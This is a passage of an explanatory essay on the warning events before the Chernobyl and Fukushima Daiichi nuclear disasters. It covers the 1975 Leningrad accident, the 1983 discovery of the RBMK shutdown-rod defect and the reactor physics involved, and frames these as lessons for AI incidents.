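# Warning events before the Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi disasters, why they were not acted on, and what they suggest about AI incidents

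## Precursor events and the reactor terms needed to follow them

The accidents at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011 are the two worst in the history of nuclear power. Smaller events before each accident revealed the flaw that later proved decisive. In 1975 a reactor of the Chernobyl type had an accident near Leningrad, and in 1983 measurements at Ignalina in Lithuania exposed a defect in that type's shutdown rods. Nuclear plants flooded at Blayais in France in 1999 and at Madras in India in 2004, and Japanese studies then raised the possibility of a tsunami higher than Fukushima Daiichi could withstand. In each case, some people knew of the flaw years before the accident, but it was not fixed in time.

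How that happens matters to any industry whose worst accidents are rare. It has recently come to matter for artificial intelligence too, where people disagree about whether a "warning shot" (a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe) would lead anyone to act in time. The nuclear cases are old enough, and investigators have studied them thoroughly enough, that we can often see where people stopped passing on a warning or acting on it.

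### What counts as a precursor event

A precursor event is an event that caused no disaster but revealed a flaw, or a chain of failures, that could cause one.

Others define precursors differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), an American study covering several industries, deliberately defines them broadly as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. This includes earthquakes and hurricanes as well as broken valves. The Academy's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) defines a precursor more narrowly, as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one.

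A near miss is an event that came close to harm. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. Six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit it, killing everyone on board. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines a near miss as a particularly severe precursor, a sequence that one further event would have turned into an accident. But the events that came closest to harm are not always the most useful to learn from. Two aircraft may pass too near each other for reasons every controller already understands, while a measurement on a reactor under test can reveal a lethal defect when nobody is in danger.

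A forecast, unlike a precursor event, does not require anything to have happened yet. In 1993, for example, the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck made a forecast about the space shuttle. They calculated the chance that foam from its external tank would damage the heat shield badly enough for hot gas to burn through on re-entry, and concluded that the problem merited attention. The foam strikes that damaged shuttles on earlier flights were precursor events. Japan's tsunami studies were forecasts, which matters for how they were received, because an owner can dispute the assumptions of a calculation more easily than the fact that a basement has flooded.

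That leaves ordinary faults, which are common at every plant. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), published by the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how the NRC decides which of them count as precursors. Its analysts estimate how much an equipment problem raised the probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase of at least one in a million makes the problem a precursor, and an increase of at least one in a thousand makes it a "significant" one. About 85 per cent of the event reports that plants file are excluded at the first screening. Since 1988 the NRC has also excluded cases where a reactor shuts down and all its safety equipment works. The failure of a cheap part can still be a precursor if safety equipment depends on it. For example, the NRC's precursors for 2024 include an oil leak from a failed gasket on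 an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State.

This method works only for flaws the analysts have put into their model. If they assume that shutdown rods always lower a reactor's power, the model will show little danger in an event where the rods raise it. The National Academy of Engineering similarly warned that a threshold for what counts as a precursor can miss serious, unanticipated events if it is set too high or too precisely, and that a precise definition may not be possible for new technologies. Its committee also noted that precursors are inherently ambiguous. What went wrong is evidence of risk, but some people will take the absence of an accident as evidence of safety.

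### From event to repair

Even if somebody understands a precursor event, the plant is no safer until someone repairs the fault. Five steps lie between the event and the repair, and the warning can be lost at any of them.

1. **Recording the event.** The United crew reported their narrow escape to the airline's new internal reporting programme.
2. **Explaining it.** Managers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio documented how signals from a relief valve stuck open had misled the control room.
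3. **Passing the explanation on.** Davis-Besse's lesson did not reach Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a stuck relief valve confused the operators a year and a half later and part of the core melted.
4. **Deciding to act.** Photographs showed debris strikes from loose foam on 65 of 79 shuttle missions, but NASA came to treat the foam loss as an acceptable risk, and in 2003 it destroyed the shuttle Columbia.
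5. **Carrying out the repair.** After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers fitted redesigned control rods to the remaining reactors of the same type.

### Controlling the chain reaction

*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear body), traces all nuclear accidents to failure in one or more of three functions: controlling reactivity, removing heat from the core, and confining radioactive material. Chernobyl began with a loss of control over reactivity, and Fukushima Daiichi with a loss of heat removal. Most of the terms needed here concern those two functions.

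A reactor gets its heat from fission. A uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. According to the NRC's *Full-Text Glossary*, the reaction sustains itself when the neutrons released in a given time at least equal those lost through escape or through absorption in material that does not fission. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from steady. If *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*. Power holds steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative.

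Operators can control a reactor because a few of its neutrons arrive late. Most, called prompt neutrons, appear at the instant of fission, but the fragments of split nuclei emit a small share after a delay of up to a minute or so. This share is the delayed neutron fraction, β, and is about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235. Suppose each generation of neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second and is 0.1 per cent larger than the last. Without delayed neutrons, power would grow roughly 22,000-fold in ten seconds. With them, the same excess takes about a minute to multiply the power by 2.7, which is slow enough for an operator to manage. But once reactivity exceeds β, prompt neutrons alone keep the reaction growing, and power rises too fast to control.

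Operators hold the balance with control rods, which absorb neutrons, so pushing a rod into the core lowers reactivity and pulling it out raises it. A scram is an emergency shutdown in which the rods are driven into the core. At Chernobyl, full insertion from the top took 18 seconds because the cooling water in the narrow channels slowed the rods.

The core of the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type used at Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl, is a stack of graphite about 7 metres high and 12 metres across. Vertical tubes running through it hold the uranium fuel. Water enters the tubes at the bottom and boils as it rises, and the steam goes straight to the turbines. The graphite slows neutrons, which makes them better at causing fission, and 211 rods control the power. A refuelling machine can change the fuel while the reactor runs. The core is so large that distant regions of it behave almost like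 separate reactors. The enclosure around it could cope with the steam from only two burst tubes at once. A Soviet commission noted in a 1991 report, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), that nobody had revised the reactor's technical design after the first plant, Leningrad. A basic weakness found at one RBMK was therefore likely to exist at the others.

The RBMK's most dangerous property was its positive void coefficient, which resulted from using graphite and water together. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity as coolant water turns to steam (engineers call the bubbles voids). Water in an RBMK absorbs neutrons, while the graphite does most of the slowing down. When the water boils away, fewer neutrons are absorbed but the graphite still slows them, so reactivity rises, which produces more heat and then more steam. In most Western reactors the water itself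 slows the neutrons, so boiling tends to damp the reaction. The RBMK's design documents gave a negative void coefficient. Calculations after the accident showed that this was true only of a fresh core, and that with the fuel mix of normal operation, a total loss of water would add four to five β. The Soviet commission attributed the high value to the designers' economic aim of getting more energy from each load of fuel.

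The operating reactivity margin, or ORM, is the control-rod absorption still in the core, counted in equivalent standard rods. A low ORM means that most of the rods are out. The lower limit at Chernobyl was 15, which operators understood as a way to keep power evenly spread across the core. They seem not to have known, or not to have had in mind, that removing rods also made the void coefficient more positive, and that a rod at the very top had to travel some way before it did any good in an emergency. The computer that calculated the ORM was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each reading, and no automatic protection depended on the result.

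### Removing the heat

After a scram stops the chain reaction, the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split nuclei continue to decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and roughly half a per cent a day later. In a reactor the size of Chernobyl Unit 4, which produced 3,200 megawatts of heat at full power, that is about 200 megawatts at first and 16 after a day. Unless this heat is removed, the water boils off and the fuel melts.

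The ultimate heat sink is the sea, river or air that finally absorbs the heat. Moving the heat there usually requires pumps, which need electricity. A shut-down plant draws this electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators on the site start. If they fail too, the plant is in station blackout, which the NRC defines as the complete loss of alternating current. Batteries can then run instruments and some valves for a matter of hours.

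Regulators knew about this danger long before 2011. The NRC's *Station Blackout* reports that emergency supplies had worked in almost every American case of lost grid power, and that the few complete blackouts had ended quickly and without serious consequences. But a risk study had found that a blackout could contribute heavily to the total risk at one of the two plants it examined. The NRC listed blackouts as an unresolved safety issue in 1979.

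A plant's design basis is the most severe set of conditions its designers made it able to withstand. For a plant on the coast, these conditions include a wave height. The NRC describes accidents beyond the design basis as possible sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Whether an accident falls outside the design basis therefore depends on a judgement about likelihood, which can be wrong.

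Spare equipment protects a plant only if the spares don't fail together. If each of two diesel generators fails to start once in a hundred tries, and the failures are independent, both fail once in ten thousand. But if both are in the same basement, one flood stops both, so the chance of losing them is at least the chance of the flood. This is called common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems. American regulations require an alternate power source to have minimal potential for failing together with the grid or the ordinary emergency supply (*Definitions*, in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook). Precursor events are especially valuable here because a risk model may simply assume independence, and a real flood or fire tests that assumption.

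### The two disasters

On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine, spinning down after a loss of outside power, could briefly drive the cooling pumps. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat. After about eleven hours at half power, the output dropped to 30 megawatts for reasons that remain unclear, while xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The operators could raise the output to only 200 megawatts, with nearly all the rods withdrawn, but ran the test anyway. The ORM was below its limit, the void coefficient was strongly positive, and the water entering the core was close to boiling. As the turbine slowed, so did its pumps, and more of the water turned to steam. After the scram, power surged and explosions tore the reactor open. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl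 Accident 1986*, an industry account, two workers died that night, 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, and some 350,000 people were evacuated.

The decisive flaw at Chernobyl was a core in which boiling raised the power. A defect in the emergency shutdown made this worse, because rods entering from the fully withdrawn position briefly added reactivity, which engineers call the positive scram effect. At a 1986 meeting in Vienna, the Soviet delegation blamed the operators almost entirely, and the IAEA's safety advisers accepted that account. In 1992 the advisers moved the emphasis to the design, though they still thought the staff's improvised changes to the test indefensible. They could not establish for certain what started the power surge. They also thought it hardly mattered whether the rods were the last step in the accident, since a defect that could have destroyed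 the reactor had been known and left uncorrected.

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and the running reactors shut down. The emergency diesels started, and the safety systems worked for about an hour until the tsunami arrived. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* gives its height as 14 to 15 metres, based on Japanese government figures. The ground stood at 10 metres at Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres at Units 5 and 6, and the plant's permit specified a design-basis tsunami of 5.7 metres. Seawater flooded generators and switchgear and disabled the pumps that carried heat to the sea. An extended station blackout followed. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew apart several reactor buildings.

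The deciding flaw at Fukushima Daiichi was common-cause failure by flooding, with a design basis set far too low. The earthquake's shaking is a weaker explanation. It exceeded the design values by up to 25 per cent in a few places, but the American Nuclear Society judged this too little to disable the safety systems, which were working until the water arrived. Units 5 and 6 allow a rough comparison. The same wave reached them, but one diesel generator, cooled by air rather than seawater, survived and supplied enough power to keep both cores cool. These two units also benefited from having already been shut down for inspection and from standing three metres higher than the others.

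### The warnings by date

The warnings before the two disasters were an accident at Leningrad, a set of measurements at Ignalina, and studies in Japan that were mostly forecasts. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the two Soviet cases had "the semblance of potential precursors to an accident" and that apparently nobody had analysed them thoroughly.

| Date | Place | Warning | Flaw concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
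| 1975 | Leningrad Unit 1, Soviet Union | Reactor accident | Unstable reactivity in the RBMK |
| 1983 | Ignalina, Soviet Lithuania | Control-rod measurements | Positive scram effect |
| 1999 | Blayais, France | Flood during a storm | Common-cause failure by flooding |
| 2004 | Madras, India | Flood from a tsunami | Common-cause failure by flooding |
| Before 2011 | Japan | Studies of flooding and tsunami height | Design basis too low at Fukushima Daiichi |

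## The 1975 accident at Leningrad Unit 1

Leningrad Unit 1, where the 1975 accident happened, was the first RBMK reactor. It was near the town of Sosnovy Bor, about 70 kilometres from Leningrad (now St Petersburg), and started up in 1973. The Soviet government wanted a series of these reactors, and its engineers used Unit 1 to find out whether the design worked before building more. In 1972 Anatoly Aleksandrov, the project's scientific head, told the builders that the unit had to start soon so that physicists could check their calculations and the state could decide about the rest of the programme. One of the plant's first shift managers later counted 2,500 technical decisions that departed from the designers' original plans.

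A ministry commission investigated the accident, but its findings remain unpublished. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the night mostly from memoirs and from comments that former staff posted online. Its main witness is Viktor Abakumov, a reactor control engineer on the shift, who wrote his analysis in 2013. He puts much of the blame on Mikhail Karrask, the senior engineer at the reactor controls. Karrask, who also wrote memoirs, thought the crew deserved a reward. Because the evidence is mostly recollection, the order of events is more certain than most of the numbers.

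### The night of 30 November

On the night of 29 to 30 November, the crew was taking one of the unit's two turbines out of service for repair. They reduced its load to zero and lowered the reactor to half power. The turbine engineer then mistakenly disconnected the other turbine's generator, which was still carrying its full load. That turbine's protection system tripped, and an automatic scram shut down the reactor. Abakumov and Karrask agree about the mistaken disconnection, so it is fairly well established. Yusov and colleagues write in their conclusion that the accident began with a restart after planned maintenance, which does not fit the testimony they quote.

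The crew now had to deal with xenon-135, the fission product that later troubled the operators at Chernobyl. Most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135. While a reactor runs steadily, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. After a shutdown there are almost no neutrons to destroy it, but the iodine keeps decaying. The xenon therefore builds up for several hours and absorbs so many neutrons that operators may be unable to bring the reactor back to full power for a day or two. Engineers call this xenon poisoning. Operators can try to overcome it by pulling out control rods, but this reduces the ORM.

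The deputy shift manager ordered the crew to get the disconnected generator running again as fast as possible. Even a two-hour stop could lose the plant more than a million kilowatt-hours of electricity, and its managers put the output plan first. According to Abakumov, the crew also feared losing its bonus, and breaking the operating rules to protect output was normal at Leningrad.

By the time the crew began the restart, xenon had used up nearly all of the ORM. Abakumov says the operators had to withdraw practically all the manual control rods to reach the lowest power they could control. He puts the ORM at that point at fewer than eight rods, which was below the plant's own limit at the time. The Soviet commission whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted says only that the staff had run the reactor with an ORM "well below 15 manual control rods". The very low margin is therefore well supported,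 but the figure of eight comes from Abakumov alone.

Karrask succeeded at the second attempt, but the chain reaction revived in only one region, around fuel channel 13-33. Xenon still suppressed it everywhere else. This can happen in a core as large as the RBMK's. Malko's technical review *The Chernobyl Reactor* says that a region of 15 to 20 fuel channels can sustain a chain reaction by itself if there is no absorber among them, and Unit 1 had 1,693 channels. Engineers already had some warning of the problem. A member of the investigating commission later recalled that, in experiments before the accident, xenon had made the power swing between the top and bottom of the core about once a day.

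In the active region, the rise in power reinforced itself because more neutrons destroyed more xenon, which raised the reactivity and produced still more neutrons. An operator watching only the total power could easily underestimate the danger. For example, if a reactor runs at a tenth of its full power but produces nearly all of that power in a twentieth of its channels, those channels carry about twice their normal load, although the reactor as a whole seems almost idle.

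The reactor had a protection system against lopsided power, which kept Karrask from raising the power further. Abakumov says his colleague Karrask got round it by turning down the signals from the neutron detectors at the side of the core. Three investigators from the institute that designed the reactor also recalled finding the manipulation, though they named nobody. Abakumov adds that a less skilled operator could not have restarted the reactor at all in that state.

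The local power soon exceeded what the fuel's metal cladding could withstand, and the cladding failed on a large scale. The pressure tube of channel 13-33 burst, and water carrying fragments of fuel poured into the graphite. A moisture alarm went off, and Karrask scrammed the reactor. Yusov and colleagues again give a different account in their conclusion, in which the scram came earlier but failed to stop the chain reaction in time. That would make the Leningrad accident a closer precedent for Chernobyl. The account in which the alarm came first is better supported, because it comes from someone who was on the shift.

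Abakumov, who is also the source for the extent of the damage, says the plant had to unload nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies from the region, which would be about 6 per cent of the core. The ruptured tube itself is not in doubt, because Karrask admitted that the crew had "burnt" channel 13-33.

The size of the release is the least certain figure. Yusov and colleagues cite estimates from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, an elevenfold range, and report contamination in the Leningrad region and Scandinavia. Nobody warned the local population. Malko gives about 10¹⁹ becquerels for Chernobyl, roughly 200 to 2,000 times the Leningrad estimates. Even a reliable total would be a poor guide to the harm unless we also knew which substances escaped.

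Karrask thought the accident could have become a Chernobyl, and claimed that the crew had saved the country from one. Abakumov disagrees, and thinks the physics of the reactor prevented it, because extra steam could not yet add enough reactivity. This is plausible for a unit that had been in commercial operation for only a year. Engineers load a new RBMK with more than 200 additional absorbers to hold down the surplus reactivity of fresh fuel, and remove them one by one as the fuel burns up. Measurements at Leningrad Unit 1, reproduced in the IAEA volume, show that the void effect was slightly negative (−0.22 β) with 211 additional absorbers in the core, but +5.1 β with 32. If many of the absorbers were still in place in November 1975, the same mistakes would have been much more dangerous a few years later.

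### The manufacturing defect and the commission of May 1976

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was in charge of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, officially attributed the accident to a manufacturing defect that had caused a fuel channel to fail. It had also developed the RBMK, ran the Leningrad plant and conducted the investigation.

Blaming a defective tube was convenient for the ministry, because the plant could replace the tube and every other RBMK could keep running. A design fault would have raised questions about all the reactors under construction or on order. On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the technical design of Chernobyl Units 3 and 4. The timing was a coincidence, since the government had had the plans since September, but the approval shows how much depended on the design being sound. No independent regulator could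 object, because the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the same ministry until 1984. This makes a motive likely but does not prove one, and someone in the ministry may have honestly believed that the tube was defective.

However, the ministry's own engineers soon asked for measures that a defective tube would not require. On 5 and 6 May 1976 the ministry set up a commission to refine the basic safety requirements for the RBMK. The resolution that created it dealt with accidents in which cooling water stops reaching the fuel. It noted that the void effect would then add reactivity, and called for an emergency shutdown fast enough to outweigh this and bring the chain reaction well below the self-sustaining level. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. The commission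 recommended that the design institute study the Kurchatov Institute's calculations, test whether the existing system was adequate, and speed up experiments on the effects of a sharp rise in steam.

These requests contradicted the reactor's safety case. The designers had calculated that when a large pipe broke, reactivity would first rise by about two β and then fall below zero as the last of the water turned to steam. They expected the reactor to shut itself down even if no control rod moved, so they had not considered how to stop it after a leak. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed reactivity rising by about five β and not falling, which meant the reactor would run away.

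The Soviet commission of 1991 argued in the IAEA volume that the 1976 resolution showed the engineers had understood the accident as a result of the reactor's design characteristics, and it called the manufacturing defect explanation "not very convincing". The commission's conclusion does not necessarily follow from the resolution, because a burst tube turns water to steam whatever caused it to burst. Engineers who sincerely blamed a defect might still have wondered what a larger rupture would do.

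But there are other reasons to doubt that a manufacturing defect caused the accident. One badly made tube cannot explain why fuel leaked in nearly a hundred channels, if Abakumov's figure is roughly right. Nor can it explain why the heads of the design institutes received reprimands along with the plant's director, its chief engineer and the whole shift. The repairs that followed dealt with reactivity and uneven power, which are unrelated to tube manufacturing.

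### What changed and what did not

After the accident, Soviet engineers raised the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8 to 2 per cent, installed automatic control for separate regions of the core, and set ORM limits of 26 and 15 rods. Later RBMKs, including Chernobyl Unit 4, had 211 control rods, compared with 179 at Leningrad Unit 1.

Richer fuel can reduce the void effect indirectly, by giving the core enough spare reactivity for operators to leave additional absorbers in place permanently. Water then accounts for a smaller share of the absorption, so losing it adds less reactivity. In 1976, engineers made the fuel slightly richer but did not make the additional absorbers permanent. As the new fuel burned up, the void effect climbed back towards +5 β. According to the Soviet commission in the IAEA volume, power at that level could tilt from one side of the core to the other within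 about three minutes, which made the reactor unstable and hard to control.

Malko reports that experiments at the end of the 1970s had shown that bringing the void effect below one β would take fuel enriched to 2.4 per cent and about 80 permanent absorbers. Soviet engineers made these changes only after Chernobyl. On the night of the disaster, Chernobyl's Unit 4 had a single additional absorber in its core. The RBMK's chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, maintained that the operating instructions strictly required special absorbers with 2 per cent fuel. But an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, written in defence of the Chernobyl operators, says the instructions contained no such requirement.

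The regional control system was a more direct response to Leningrad. It used detectors inside the core to correct the power region by region, and a local protection system worked alongside it. But both systems operated only above a tenth of full power. Below that, operators had only the detectors around the side of the core, all at mid-height, which could not show how power was distributed inside it. The IAEA's advisers wrote that an operator in this range had to rely mainly on experience and intuition. Every restart passes through this range, including the one that went wrong at Leningrad. Chernobyl's final test was also in this range, at about 6 per cent of full power.

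The faster shutdown system was not installed before the Chernobyl disaster. In December 1984 a Soviet science council approved proposals to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with safety regulations, but its experts ignored some of the characteristics that contributed to the disaster sixteen months later. The table compares the repairs made after Leningrad with those made after Chernobyl, using figures from the IAEA and Malko.

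| Feature | Before the Leningrad accident | Chernobyl Unit 4 in 1986 | After Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 1.8% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Permanent additional absorbers | None required | None required | About 80 |
| Lowest permitted ORM | No 15-rod limit | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Time for full rod insertion | About 18 seconds | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | None | 24 rods, acting within 2.5 seconds |

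### The 15-rod rule

Under the new ORM limits, the staff needed the chief engineer's permission to keep running below 26 rods and had to shut the reactor down below 15. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nothing in the RBMK's documents told operators that a low ORM could make an emergency shutdown dangerous. Operators at Chernobyl and the other RBMK plants therefore assumed that the limits concerned only the distribution of power in the reactor.

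This interpretation was reasonable and partly right. At Leningrad, Karrask had too few rods left to even out the power, and a small region of the core overheated. An operator who knew the full story of the accident might well have explained the rule the same way. But that explanation left out what a low ORM did to the void effect and the shutdown rods.

In 1980 the design institute produced a study of the factors that affected the RBMK's safety. It found that lowering the ORM shifted almost every reactivity coefficient, including the void coefficient, in the positive direction. It also found that at low power, power in one part of the core could peak at more than ten times the average, which is close to what had happened at Leningrad. Designers later used the study in the safety analysis for a planned extension of the Chernobyl plant, but the people running the existing units did not receive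 the warning.

They could not have worked it out from their procedures either. The Soviet commission in the IAEA volume found that the ORM was missing from the list of important operating parameters. Unit 4 exploded during a planned shutdown, and the section on planned shutdowns did not require anyone to monitor the ORM.

The staff's conduct on the day before the Chernobyl disaster is still disputed. On the morning of 25 April 1986 the plant's computer gave an ORM of 13.2 rods, and the staff kept the reactor at about half power for hours. The Soviet commission regarded this as a violation and assumed it was deliberate. According to Nuclear Engineering International's article, the computer had left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods, so the true margin was at least 15. The commission knew about the omission and still blamed the staff, although it concluded that this breach had not caused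 the accident. The ORM was certainly too low the following night. It was later calculated to have been eight rods shortly before the explosion, close to Abakumov's figure for Leningrad.

The staff might have behaved differently if they had known the reason for the rule. The article says they took the limit seriously because uneven power can itself cause a major accident. That may be true, but the reason people have for a rule affects what they do when they are close to breaking it. An operator who thinks the limit protects the spread of power can look at the instruments, decide that the spread is manageable and carry on, assuming that the emergency button will work if things go wrong. An operator who knew that a low ORM made the button itself unreliable would have had a much stronger reason to stop.

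### What Chernobyl's staff knew

Chernobyl had its own warning in 1982, when fuel failed in Unit 1. The IAEA's advisers listed this failure with the Leningrad accident as a sign of major weaknesses in the RBMK and in how plants operated it, and concluded that the two events had led to very limited changes at most. They did not explain in that passage how the fuel had failed, so the comparison is better evidence that the responses were similar than that the physical causes were. The 1982 failure happened at Chernobyl itself, less than four years before the disaster, so distance from the event cannot explain the weak response.

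The advisers also found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, and blamed poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants. But according to Yusov and colleagues, the ministry that ran Leningrad deliberately excluded the Ministry of Power, which Chernobyl belonged to and which was preparing to start up RBMKs there and at Kursk. It barred the Ministry of Power's representatives from the investigation and would not let them read the investigation's papers.

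Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad when the accident happened. By his own account, he went to the control room the next day and tried to find out about it from the shift log, but could not because the plant's director had forbidden the staff to share such information with anyone from the Ministry of Power. Borets later became deputy head of the Chernobyl department that commissioned and tested equipment.

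## The 1983 discovery that RBMK shutdown rods could raise power

Borets could not find out what had happened at Leningrad, but the next warning came partly from his own plant, Chernobyl. In November and December 1983, engineers starting up two new RBMKs, Chernobyl Unit 4 and Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania, measured how the core responded when control rods entered it from the fully withdrawn position. For the first few seconds, the rods could add reactivity instead of removing it. Chernobyl Unit 4 exploded less than two and a half years later, seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.

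Most of the evidence about this defect is in the 1992 IAEA volume. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote the main text and reprinted two Soviet reports with it. One is by the commission already mentioned, which worked for the state nuclear regulator. The other is by a working group that included the heads of the RBMK's design institute and the Kurchatov Institute. All three groups accept that the defect existed, but they disagree about how much it contributed to the disaster.

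### How a shutdown rod could add reactivity

An RBMK control rod moved up and down in its own channel of cooling water. The upper part of the rod absorbed neutrons. A length of graphite called a displacer hung below this absorber on a telescopic link, and kept water out of the space the absorber left when operators raised the rod. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer increased the difference in absorption between a raised rod and a lowered one, which gave operators more control from each rod.

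With the rod fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water each above and below it. In a scram the whole rod moved down, so the absorber replaced water at the top of the core, which lowered reactivity, while the graphite displacer replaced water at the bottom, which raised it.

The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second and took 18 seconds to insert fully. For about the first 3 seconds, the displacer pushed out the 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In that time the absorber also moved only 1.25 metres, through the edge of the core, where a rod has relatively little effect.

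The fall in reactivity at the top did not always make up for the rise at the bottom, because the top and bottom of so large a core affected each other only weakly. According to the Soviet commission in the IAEA volume, a layer of the core 0.7 to 2 metres thick, depending on its condition, could sustain a chain reaction by itself. The layer in which graphite replaced water was 1.25 metres thick. Power could therefore rise uncontrollably at the bottom while falling at the top.

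The earliest design would not have had this problem. A 1965 draft specified absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole height of the core, and set aside 68 rods for emergency shutdown. The designers later shortened most of the absorbers to 6 metres and then to 5, and reserved only about 20 rods for emergencies. When they added more rods to newer reactors, they kept the same rod design.

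The designers also did not expect to drop all the rods very often. An RBMK could supply a large share of the electricity on its grid, and they thought it unacceptable for such a plant to stop abruptly whenever an alarm went off. Their system was meant to reduce the power in a controlled way in most emergencies, and to shut the reactor down completely only if the plant lost all its electricity. The Soviet commission objected that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it served the grid, when its purpose was safety.

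### Why the number of withdrawn rods mattered

A rod already inserted at least 1.25 metres was much safer. No water remained under its displacer to push out, and its absorber had entered the core, so inserting it further lowered reactivity immediately. The danger came from rods at the very top, and a low ORM usually meant there were many of them.

After the disaster, the design institute calculated what a scram would do at different values of the ORM. The Soviet commission gives these results in the IAEA volume:

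| ORM | Effect of a scram on reactivity |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong reduction |
| About 15 rods | Reduction of less than one β in the first 6 seconds |
| 7 rods | Increase throughout the first 8 seconds |

At an ORM of 7, reactivity stayed positive for 8 seconds, even though the water was gone after 3 seconds. By then the chain reaction had moved away from the absorbers. Calculations for the night of the disaster show nearly all the power shifting to the lower part of the core. After 8 seconds the rods had travelled only 3.2 metres from the top, less than half the height of the core.

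Even an ORM of 15, the lowest the rules allowed, left the reactor with a weak emergency system. A scram would remove less than one β of reactivity in 6 seconds, while losing the cooling water could add about five.

The ORM was also a poor guide to the danger because it measured total absorption but not the positions of individual rods. An operator could reach 15 by fully inserting 15 rods and leaving the rest at the top, where each would push out a column of water during a scram. The same total spread over many partly inserted rods would be far safer. INSAG wrote that Chernobyl's staff apparently thought any arrangement totalling at least 15 was acceptable, which it called "far from true". INSAG also came to doubt whether the ORM was a suitable safety measure.

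### The measurements and the letter of December 1983

Before a new reactor produces electricity, engineers carry out a "physical start-up", in which they load the fuel, begin the chain reaction at very low power and measure how the core responds to changes, including rod movements. At Ignalina and Chernobyl, these measurements were a nearly ideal way to discover a defect because they revealed it without an accident.

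The commissions in charge of the two start-ups recognised the problem and proposed limiting how far operators could withdraw the manual control rods, and redesigning the rods so that there was no water underneath. They also suggested cooling the rod channels with a thin film of water, which would leave no column of water for the displacer to push out. Nobody had carried out any of these proposals by April 1986.

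On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute described the danger in a letter, which the Soviet commission quotes in the IAEA volume. The institute gave the example of a reactor whose power falls by half because one of its turbines has been switched off. Xenon then reduces the ORM and distorts the distribution of power between the top and bottom of the core, and a scram in this state might add reactivity. The institute wrote, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations."

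This example was close to what happened at Chernobyl. On 25 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 reduced the reactor to half power and then disconnected one turbine. Xenon used up much of the ORM, but the margin recovered during the day. The fatal shortage developed after a second power reduction that night, through the same physical process the institute had described. The institute's warning about other dangerous situations was also correct.

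The institute asked the designers to remove the column of water under the displacer. It also wanted them to re-examine possible accidents using the measured behaviour of the rods, and to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods until this work was finished. The Soviet commission thought these steps might have prevented the disaster.

Some engineers may have known about the problem long before 1983. On 22 February 1977 the RBMK's chief designer put forward proposal No. 264, under which an emergency signal would also drive a set of short rods up into the lower part of the core, where they would absorb neutrons where the displacers were adding reactivity. The commission says the proposal was meant to offset the effect of the displacers, which would mean that the designer knew of that effect more than six years before the Ignalina measurements. But the commission was writing after the disaster,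 and the engineers of 1977 may have had a more general improvement in mind. The proposal was never adopted at most RBMK units, including Chernobyl Unit 4.

Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, puts the first warning even earlier. He had written the programme for the turbine test, was in the control room on the night of the disaster, and later went to prison for his part in it. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he wrote that in 1976, after the Leningrad accident, investigators had recommended changing the rods' design. He had strong reasons to emphasise what the designers knew, and he does not say what fault the investigators had found in the rods. Still, his claim and proposal No. 264 both suggest that the 1983 measurements confirmed a weakness that specialists had begun to suspect.

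### The designer's recommendation

The design institute replied by letter on 2 February 1984, six weeks after the Kurchatov Institute's letter, and accepted that the rods could add reactivity. It had considered several technical remedies, including more short rods and rods without displacers, but the chief designer did not carry them out. Instead, he recommended that operators completely withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least 0.5 metres inside the core.

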